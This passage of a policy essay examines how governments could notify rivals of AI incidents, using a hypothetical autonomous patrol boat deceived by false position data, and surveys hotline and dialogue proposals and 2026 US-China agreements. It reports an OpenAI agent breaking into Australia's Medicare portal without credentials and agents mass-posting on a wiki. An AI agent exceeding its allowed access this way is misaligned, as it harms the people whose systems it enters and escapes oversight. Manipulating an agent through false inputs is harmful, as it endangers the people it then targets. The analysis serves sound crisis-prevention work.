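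Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Australia about four weeks later, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, just before the weekend. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

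The email was rather good. It explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and listed what the model had done, including creating a small test file. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, which is more careful than saying there had been no access, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia could test the central claim on its own server, and by 15 September it had confirmed the weakness.

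Australia was angry mostly about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). He raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Australia is a United States ally, and its government treated the breach as a company's failure. If the portal had belonged to a rival of the United States, that rival's government might well have suspected American intelligence, and Washington could not have explained the incident because it had not yet been told about it.

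A could be in a similar position if a contractor built the patrol agent and keeps its detailed logs. The watch officer would know from shore radar that the boat was in the wrong place, but might have to call the company to learn what the agent had read and whether the other boats were running the same software. Before answering, the company would have to consider its legal position, its customers and its share price. It might also announce the incident too early. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. If A's contractor did the same, B's leaders could learn from the news that somebody had manipulated the boat while A's officers were still deciding whether to tell them.

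## What have experts proposed for notifying rivals of AI malfunctions?

A's officers would find it easier to decide what to tell B if the two governments had settled it in advance. Since 2021 researchers, most of them American, have proposed several agreements and communication links for accidents involving AI. These proposals mostly concern machines that malfunction or behave unexpectedly, and few cover outsiders who manipulate the machines.

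### Rules for autonomous craft

In their 2021 CNAS report on AI and stability, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Their models included the 1972 naval agreement and prize law, the rules developed over several centuries about which ships a warship or privateer could attack or seize in wartime. Captains at sea had to act on their own, much as an autonomous craft does, so it helped to have rules that everybody already knew.

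The agreement would say how autonomous craft should behave towards another state's forces, mainly at sea and in the air. Governments would share information about plans to deploy such craft in disputed areas. Their militaries would have a way to consult each other, possibly including a hotline for use during incidents. Horowitz and Scharre present this as a preliminary idea and do not work out what an officer would say on the hotline.

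Its main advantage is that a rival can check compliance by watching the craft, without seeing any software. After the strike, B can see that A's boat broke the rules but can't tell why.

One rule that Horowitz and Scharre suggest might have prevented the strike. A state could declare that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired upon, and if every state did so, the craft would not start a fight. Whoever deceived A's boat only had to make a coastguard ship look like an approaching attacker, but under this rule they would have had to fake an attack as well. Navies may not accept the rule, though, because a small boat that waits for the first shot may not survive it. Horowitz and Scharre themselves point to the First World War, when submarines could obey prize law only by surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

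They also suggest keeping autonomous craft out of some areas, such as waters that two states claim. This would have kept A's boat away from where it fired. But a government that withdraws its boats may seem to be weakening its claim, so states find it hardest to agree on keeping craft out of the most dangerous waters.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise the US government, took up the idea in its final report the same year. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* suggested that the United States, Russia and China could work on such an agreement. It also suggested that the three could build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would prevent a conflict from escalating in certain situations without human intervention. If A's boats had a tripwire that blocked all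 further fire after the first shot, the second boat would be much less dangerous at 03:50.

The commissioners opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they thought states would refuse to let foreign inspectors read the weapons' code at short notice, which would be necessary to check compliance. They suggested research on weapons that keep records that others can authenticate, so that inspectors could spot-check the records if they suspected a breach.

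*Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) pays more attention to what happens after an accident. Its proposed "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" would include a protocol for skirmishes that involve autonomous systems, with ways for both governments to step back from a conflict neither wants. It would also set a minimum standard of responsibility and accountability. A and B would need both the protocol and the standard, because B would probably accept A's admission of responsibility for the boat more easily than the rest of A's message.

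### Announcing that a craft is out of control

Shugart, who found the gaps in the existing naval rules, also proposed how to fill them, and he develops the proposal in a longer study, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). The United States would first declare, ideally with its allies, that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft, and then negotiate small amendments with China. More ambitious measures would follow, such as radio frequencies for talking to uncrewed craft, a promise not to blind their navigation sensors or control links, and a way to tell the other side that a craft has "gone rogue".

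The promise not to blind sensors comes closest to a rule against manipulation. But it has the same weakness as the 1989 agreement on military activities, because it doesn't cover feeding a sensor false data.

The announcement that a craft has gone rogue is more useful to A, because it describes the craft's condition and leaves the cause open. B's commander could avoid or stop the second boat without first deciding whether to believe a claim of manipulation. But the wording would need care. Shugart means a craft that is no longer under effective control, while A's second boat may still respond to every order and only have its position wrong. A careful officer might hesitate to call that "out of control". The boat cannot raise the alarm itself, because its agent has not detected the error.

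A state could also abuse the announcement by ordering an attack and then declaring the attacker rogue. Shugart's general advice is to build agreements around things the other side can verify. B can see where a boat is, how it is moving, what lights and markings it carries and what it broadcasts. B can't readily tell whether a person is steering the boat remotely or under what conditions it may fire. A promise that the second boat will turn north at 03:30 would meet his standard.

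Shugart expects only limited benefit from these measures in a serious crisis and warns that either side may set them aside. He tested his proposals in a tabletop exercise, in which participants played through an invented crisis. He notes that modern naval warfare favours whoever strikes effectively first. A commander who believes that may prefer to sink a boat at once, even after hearing that its owner has lost control of it.

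### A hotline for AI incidents

In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop that looked at AI models in general, not just autonomous craft. According to Shoker and colleagues, participants wanted hotlines to help clarify "who" or "what" had caused a military escalation.

The owner may struggle to answer that question too. Shoker and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In their account, the ship's combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected the error, but the crew stayed with the first identification. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged that it was an airliner, but kept quiet because he trusted the system more than his own judgment. An American officer on a hotline that day could not have truthfully said that only a machine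 or only a person was at fault.

The participants also suggested that states and companies share information about incidents, perhaps through a body like the emergency response teams for computer security. They left large questions open, including what counts as an incident, why anyone would take part and how to make sure that reports are accurate. Shoker and colleagues mention prompt injection as a technical weakness but do not connect it with the hotline. They do warn that in a world with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communication between the other two. State C could do this after tricking A's boat, because it would have a strong reason to make A's explanation look false.

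Ruhl proposed a dedicated AI hotline between the United States and China or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. Either would cover both military and civilian systems. In his military example, an American autonomous system in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military tells the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended. In his civilian example, China learns that an advanced AI system from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating money on global stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure.

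Ruhl would back this up with an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971. It could also require notice of large AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. If A had given such notice of its patrol boats, B's commander might already have known that they could fire without human approval, and might have found "nobody ordered this" less strange.

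Ruhl does not discuss manipulation, but the 1971 US-Soviet agreement he uses as a model contains most of what a state would need to report that its AI agent may have been manipulated. The agreement requires notice of accidents, planned launches, unexplained incidents and signs of interference with warning systems. Ruhl borrows only the first two, but lawyers could add the others with little redrafting.

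The proposals so far are similar partly because they come from a small circle of people. The NSCAI cited Horowitz and Scharre, Kahn has written with Horowitz, Shugart did his study at the think tank that published Horowitz and Scharre, and Ruhl manages the fund that paid for that study. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would want the same. There is a little direct evidence that some Chinese officers might. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, wrote in February 2020 in favour of confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

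### A lean civilian channel

The most detailed proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. In mid-2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, Karson and Koh published the institute's provisional recommendations for a US-China channel. The channel would be voluntary and carry only technical information about incidents, and the two countries would stay in practice through regular exchanges between emergencies.

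Their definition of an AI incident covers single events that put lives or property at risk and call for an urgent, large-scale response. The cause may be "malfunction, compromise, misuse, or unexpected behavior". The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. "Compromise" matters most to A because it covers a system that an outsider has interfered with. But it is less clear that one boat firing on one ship requires a large-scale response. The danger lies in what B might do next, and a cautious official could decide that the event itself was too small to report.

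Karson and Koh propose three tiers to govern when and how the two governments would use the channel. They base the tiers on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. According to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026), a set of Forum slides from a workshop at the American standards agency, sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, while a report goes to a designated authority within a set time after an incident. Karson and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because a regulator can demand a report, and neither government would accept the other as its regulator.

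Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could lead on the American side, since it already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements to test new models from the main American developers, would supply the technical knowledge. The Chinese hosts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Karson and Koh also consider putting the regulator in charge, so that messages reach technical experts at once. They chose civilian agencies because they think political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military links.

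Finding the right offices may be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in governing advanced AI and concludes that none is clearly responsible for reducing risks with China. It describes a similar problem on the Chinese side.

In the patrol boat case, a civilian channel would also be indirect. A's watch officer would have to alert the navy's headquarters, which would alert the foreign ministry. The ministry would then write to its counterpart in B, which would have to contact B's navy. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch got lost on a similar route inside the Russian government.

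### A standing dialogue with the military inside

In a later IAPS paper, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend something larger, a permanent dialogue. Officials would use it to agree on shared definitions of risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up incident notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review what happened.

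Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group of appointed representatives to oversee several subgroups. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, on both the military and civilian sides. The two governments would introduce this structure in phases. For physical military AI systems, such as an armed boat, Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels, including the Defense Telephone Link.

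Karson Elmgren helped write both IAPS proposals, so the change probably develops the same thinking. It fixes the worst problem of the civilian channel by including people who understand armed boats and might be able to stop one. Including industry would also help if A's contractor holds the detailed logs. But a quarrel over Taiwan could now close the military half of the dialogue, which is the danger the civilian channel was meant to avoid. The patrol boat incident would also go through a telephone link that needed 48 hours' notice for a call, so much depends on how the governments adapt it.

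Godek and Elmgren model their format on the US-China maritime consultations of 1998, which they think show that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, narrow and useful to both. Those consultations did last, but the months of delay after the Hainan collision showed that they could be slow. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking. That seems right, since 27 minutes were lost in the Deir ez-Zor incident when the people on the crisis line didn't know each other, but the officers on duty at night need the habit too.

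### A link that still works in a war

All these proposals assume that a message can get through. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has been working on that problem since before the current interest in AI incidents. Its *CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes a simple device called the Puck, which would let leaders of nuclear-armed states send each other text messages within minutes. A second component, the Broker, would route each message through the network.

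CATALINK's design is open-source so that governments that distrust each other can all examine it. *Last Chance*, the Nautilus Institute's report on an early workshop about the idea, explains that CATALINK would add to existing hotlines without replacing them, and would send messages by several routes so that many parties could connect in extreme conditions. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports that a later workshop looked at adding satellites and mesh networks, in which devices pass messages along without a central hub.

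The main argument for such a system comes from Founders Pledge, the philanthropic adviser where Ruhl works. It says that the most important pairs of rivals already have hotlines, but that these mix Cold War equipment with modern technology and may not survive the wars they are supposed to limit. In December 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology was still presenting CATALINK as a "blueprint" in *New Video Narrated by Rose Gottemoeller*.

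For A and B, the speed and the written format are about right. A link with many members would also let A tell other governments the same thing at the same time, before a rumour reached them. But CATALINK connects national leaders, and A's watch officer can't easily wake and brief a head of government before 03:50. The design also leaves it entirely to the sender to decide what the message says.

### The proposals side by side

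| Proposal | Trigger | Caller | Content | Proof required | Adversary-induced action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement: CNAS, Kahn | Encounter or accident involving an autonomous system | Militaries | Planned deployments; answers to questions; steps to avoid conflict | None beyond the craft's visible behaviour | No separate category |
| The same agreement in the version of the NSCAI | Behaviour that breaks agreed rules | Governments of the US, Russia and China | Rules of behaviour; limits on automatic escalation | Possibly authenticated records, open to spot checks | No separate category |
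| Rules for uncrewed craft: Shugart | Loss of effective control | The craft's owner | "This craft has gone rogue" | None, but prefers facts a rival can observe | Fits if "loss of control" includes deception |
| Workshop hotline: Shoker and colleagues | Escalation with an unclear cause | Rival governments; AI companies for incident sharing | Who or what was responsible | Left open | Mentions prompt injection, but not for the hotline |
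| AI hotline: Ruhl | Military or civilian AI accident | Leaders or militaries | "This is unintended" | None | Not discussed, though the 1971 model covers interference |
| Civilian channel: Karson and Koh | Urgent malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour | Civilian agencies | Technical facts, without attribution | None | Included, unless clearly adversarial and attributed to a state |
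| Standing dialogue: Godek and Elmgren | Depends on the shared definitions | Civilian and military officials | Depends on the agreed procedures | Joint review afterwards | Depends on the shared definitions |
| CATALINK: Institute for Security and Technology | A leader's decision | Leaders of nuclear-armed states | Any text | None for the claim itself | Can carry it, but has no category for it |

None of the proposals requires a government to prove anything before it sends a message, which suits the first hour after an incident. Only Karson and Koh explicitly separate hostile acts from other incidents.

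### Who decides that an incident is adversarial?

Karson and Koh want their channel to handle shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by groups outside government and theft by third parties. They would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" through other mechanisms, which they do not name.

At 03:19, A suspects that somebody deceived its boat but does not know whether a state was behind it. Read literally, the exclusion does not apply yet, because the incident is neither clear nor attributed, so A may use the channel. Karson and Koh mention a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries as a reason for having such a channel.

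However, State A's lawyers know that B may turn out to be responsible, and under the rule they may advise waiting until the investigators are sure. B's officials may think the rule's exclusion already applies, because a boat belonging to A has fired on their ship, which looks to them both clearly adversarial and easy to attribute. They could refuse the message on the ground that A is using a channel for accidents to excuse an attack.

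The rule could also cause trouble a few days later, if A starts on the AI channel and its investigators then find evidence against B. Under the rule, A should then move the matter to another channel. B would notice the move and take it as an accusation, perhaps before A had decided to make one. If technical officials were still working out which of A's boats were safe, their exchange might stop too.

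There is still a good case for the exclusion. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past US-China efforts have turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated disputes. An accusation of sabotage would be an unusually big grievance. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want to keep the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation, and to exclude disputes such as export controls.

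Some Chinese experts appear to want similar limits. An essay from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, recommends organising the dialogue around shared risks, using three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state groups, malfunction, and risks to society as a whole. None of these covers a government manipulating another government's weapon.

Karson and Koh expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part in the channel, and they think the best safeguard is that both governments fear the same events about equally. Both governments lose from a malfunction, but a government that manipulated the other's agent presumably expected to gain and has no reason to help explain what happened. Accusing that government would also require revealing intelligence to it. The technical staff at either end could not settle the accusation,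 and they might lose the working relationship that makes them useful for everything else.

These are strong reasons to keep accusations out of the channel, but weaker reasons to exclude the incidents themselves. Karson and Koh say that the channel is not a place for attribution. If the two governments barred attribution from messages but stopped excluding whole incidents, A could report that false data from an unknown source had caused its boat to fire. Any later accusation would go through diplomats. The separation would be imperfect, because B would guess what the diplomats were discussing. But the technical exchange could continue, and B's commander would still need to know where A's other boats were, regardless of who had manipulated the first one.

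## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents?

In September 2026, after several narrower statements, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have published only a few sentences about it, much less than any of the think tanks proposed.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The agreement applies only to nuclear weapons, so it would not cover State A's patrol boats. It also does not require either side to notify the other of anything.

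During President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. He said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Such groups might well want to trick a military agent, but the planned protocol was about guarding models and did not cover what to tell a rival after an attack.

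Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the visit and finds that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. She calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity". Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped make dialogue on AI more practical. Ambiguity can help two leaders who both need to announce a success, but it would hinder an incident hotline, because the duty officers on both ends need to mean the same thing by "incident".

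Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's return visit to Washington. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

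The people who negotiated the channel also negotiate tariffs. They are senior and meet often, which should help the channel survive, but they also quarrel often. Another problem is that a coastguard commander does not normally receive urgent messages from a finance ministry.

### One channel, two announcements

On 24 September, Trump said AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The White House nevertheless announced an agreement late the next evening, and the Chinese State Council confirmed it on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

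| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

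The two governments' wording is so close that the negotiators probably settled on one text and each government then put in its own name for the technology. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use it, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text does not use it. Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far more capable than any human, so a lawyer could argue that the channel does not cover a patrol boat's software.

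China's account of the leaders' meeting goes further. It says the two countries agreed that they can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and it affirms that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks the second phrase echoes the 2024 nuclear statement, though the phrase is much broader. Feeding a weapon false data could count as abuse of AI, but neither government has publicly said that it does.

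### A separate promise between the militaries

The summit also produced a promise, announced by China's Foreign Ministry, that the two governments would sign a memorandum on how their militaries should avoid crises and communicate during them. This may matter more to A's watch officer. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the ministry's one-page statement had few details. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on military dialogue and working-level contact was an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

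A military link would reach people who can order a boat to turn round. Calls on the existing link have required two days' notice, and Beijing has left American calls unanswered in several crises. If the memorandum required an officer on each side to answer at any hour, A could use the link at 03:19 whether or not the AI channel was working.

Officers using such a link could still report only what they know how to describe. The September announcements also left open how the two arrangements would fit together. Suppose A's civilian officials report a suspected manipulation on the AI channel, while A's navy, which is more cautious, tells B's navy only that it is investigating. B would then have two accounts from one government and would reasonably wonder which was true.

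### What November added

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

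The alerts would concern incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), which cites remarks released by the Treasury. That suits A in one way, because A would be reporting on its own boat and would not have to accuse anyone. But Bessent was talking about advanced models that companies test and release, and the software that steers an armed boat may not be such a model. He also described only alerts, whereas the 1971 nuclear agreement lets a government ask the other side about an unexplained incident. B would want to ask if A said nothing.

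Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was. At the wider Asia-Pacific meeting that day, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

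The news most relevant to armed boats came the day after, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A's boats may fire without human approval, which would break the first version but might not break the second, since one boat shooting at a suspected attacker is hardly a major military action. The public knows of the agreement from Bessent's account of a private conversation, so it is hard to tell which version Xi accepted, if he accepted either in those words.

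If A and B had made the broader promise, a person would have had to approve the shot at 03:12. That person might have checked shore radar, as the watch officer did seven minutes later, and stopped the shot. Or they might have looked at the same false track as the agent and approved it. If A had broken the promise, it would have to begin its message to B by admitting that.

Xinhua announced in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that officials would hold the next round of their dialogue in November. That round was still due on 17 November, and it is unclear whether officials then held a separate session around the summit or left the subject to the presidents. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them another chance to settle the details.

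### What is still missing

The day after the announcement, Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be grave enough for the channel and what the two sides would tell each other. Bessent has since described the incidents it would cover as "serious". B would certainly call a strike on its coastguard ship serious. A's AI officials might agree but still consider it a matter for the navy.

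It is also not publicly known who would operate the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Treasury has led for the United States, and the Commerce and Foreign Ministries have spoken for China. None of the three commands military forces. The Commerce Ministry talks about follow-up within the trade consultations, while the Foreign Ministry talks about "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels", as Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

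Bessent wants the warnings to be prompt, but he hasn't given a deadline for sending or answering one, or a start date for the channel. If the officials on duty have an hour to acknowledge a message, A's second boat will have had B's ship in range for some time before anyone answers.

The two governments have not said publicly whether military systems, or systems that somebody has manipulated, are covered. This helps A, because the word "incident" implies no cause. A could report that its boat had fired and that the cause was not yet known, much as the 1971 agreement allows for nuclear weapons. That would change if the negotiators excluded clearly adversarial incidents that a government has attributed to a state, as Karson and Koh suggest.

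Some of this may exist in documents that neither side has released. A secret list of triggers would work well enough for duty officers who had a copy, but the coastguard commander who had to decide by 03:50 would also need to know about it.

### A measure that nobody can enforce

Lonergan would judge the dialogue and the channel in the September agreement as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Her test is whether they make the two rivals less opaque to each other. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

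That seems the right standard, and it makes the lack of verification less damaging than it sounds. Cheating on a weapons limit can give a government a hidden advantage for years, while a false incident notice gains it hours at most and will probably keep it from being believed the next time. But half an hour matters a great deal in the patrol boat case, so B has more reason to fear a false notice there than one about a misbehaving chatbot.

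Lonergan also explains why both governments might want such a measure despite their rivalry. Both expect AI to improve intelligence, targeting and command, and both worry about how it could affect decisions on nuclear weapons. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation", so its interest predates the current diplomacy. She adds that China also regards AI as a risk to the security of the Communist Party. Chinese officials might therefore want to be told about incidents that Americans would not consider security incidents, and the two sides could spend a long time on definitions before they discussed armed boats.

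Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, put more weight on regular communication than on a written agreement. They were responding to the incident line that American officials had proposed before the Washington summit. They wrote as the summit ended, apparently before the White House had published its fact sheet, and described the leaders as parting without a formal AI agreement. There is now an agreement, but it contains so little that their case for regular communication still holds up well. Two governments that cannot yet define an AI incident can still send each other a test message every few hours, as the American and Russian nuclear centres do, and at least find out who answers.

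### Could the talks do harm?

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes analysts who expected the talks to produce modest steps at best. One of them, Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". An incident channel is a modest step. It requires neither country to give up a model, a chip or a weapon, so competition is a weaker argument against it than against a pause or a treaty.

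More worryingly, each side may treat the talks as part of the competition. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). In May, Bessent had attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead. If each government believes the other entered the talks out of weakness, each may expect concessions and stop answering when it doesn't get them.

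There is a little evidence against this. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips on 16 November, and Xi still met Trump three days later and spoke warmly about the relationship. But that warmth seems to depend heavily on the two leaders. Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A channel that works only while its founders are in office and on good terms would fail in the kind of crisis that A and B are in.

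The channel could also make silence more dangerous. Without a channel, B learns nothing when A doesn't call. Once B's leaders have been told that A will report serious incidents promptly, they may take half an hour of silence to mean that A ordered the attack. This expectation also gives A a reason to report, but A can do so only if it has somewhere to send the message. The risk is therefore greatest after two governments have announced a channel and before they have staffed it. As far as the public knows, Washington and Beijing were at that stage in November.

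### Talks among more countries

Other states cannot use a link between Washington and Beijing, and multilateral talks offer them little comparable. China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but the United States opposes global rules. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for governments to be able to switch off military systems that behave in unintended ways, but it does not call for them to tell a rival when a system has done so.

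The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen has no timetable. Putin said their declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents is probably the closest thing to a notification channel that many states already share. If A and B had both joined it, A could treat the false position data as a cyber incident and look up whom to call in B. A diplomat or computer security specialist would answer and would then have to contact the coastguard.

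## What could the first messages say, minute by minute?

Suppose A and B have a working channel, with an officer on duty at each end. A's watch officer still has to decide what to write. No government has published a format for reporting an attack by an AI agent that someone may have manipulated, so the timeline, form and sample message below are an illustration for A and B, based on the rules that armed forces and AI companies use for other incidents.

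### Why the cause can wait

A wants to tell B that nobody ordered the attack, that it has stopped the boats, and that it suspects manipulation. The watch officer can check within minutes whether anyone sent an order to fire, and can see on shore radar whether a boat has stopped. But investigators need detailed logs, and perhaps weeks, to establish manipulation. If A waits until it can support all three statements, B's commander will hear nothing before 03:50.

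Armed forces already separate the event from its cause when they report to their own headquarters. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Operations Event/Incident Report (OPREP-3) Reporting* (2013) requires a unit to phone the national command centre within 15 minutes of learning of an event of national interest, and to send a written message within an hour. For lesser incidents the limits are 30 minutes and six hours. The first call about a lesser incident needs only the date, time, place, unit and a general description, and the caller may not delay it to find out more. Semper Admin Portal's *Operations Event Incident Reporting* still lists the 15-minute rule and makes the watch officer or operations duty officer responsible for reporting. But these officers report to their own side, and A's government would have to give its watch officer permission in advance to tell B the same information.

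OpenAI waited to share its findings after its agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Sorting incidents by cause can also delay a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes OpenAI agents that wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI treated this as misalignment rather than a security incident, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways it did not intend. Its leaders reportedly knew for weeks before the public did.

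A draft industry scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is meant to prevent this. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reasonably warns that a deadline produces premature and unreliable reports if it assumes that someone has already found the root cause. The Forum therefore wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. A can't wait that long, but it can avoid the problem by leaving the cause out of its first message or marking it as unknown.

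### The first ten minutes

The timeline starts at 03:19, when the watch officer realises what has happened. The officer already knows about the coastguard ship, the wrong position and the second boat, and can see from a quick look at the command records that nobody sent an order to fire.

The statement "Nobody ordered this attack" would be true but incomplete, because A had given its boats standing permission to fire on suspected attackers. B will work that out anyway, so A should disclose the permission itself. Saying "nobody in A wanted this" would go too far, because the officer can vouch only for the chain of command, and someone else in A's forces might have fed the boat the false data.

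"We have stopped the boats" could mean that A has sent an order, that the boats have acknowledged it, or that radar shows them obeying. A should say which. An acknowledgement is weak evidence if it comes from the deceived agent. If the second boat is wrong about its position, an order to return to harbour could send it the wrong way, but it can stop its engines or steer north by compass without knowing where it is.

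A can start its report of the suspected manipulation with what it has observed. An older order from a Marine air wing, 3d MAW (2001), limits reports to who, what, where and when, and forbids speculation. Under that standard, A could say "the boat's reported position was wrong by several miles" but not "somebody hacked our boat". A should still mention its suspicion, clearly labelled as such, because B's ships may be receiving the same false signals. It should not call the attack a malfunction, because that is also a claim about the cause.

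### A form for the first message

In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, A's first message is for incident response rather than incident reporting. Its purpose is to contain the damage while it is happening, so any field that doesn't help B's commander avoid further harm can be sent later.

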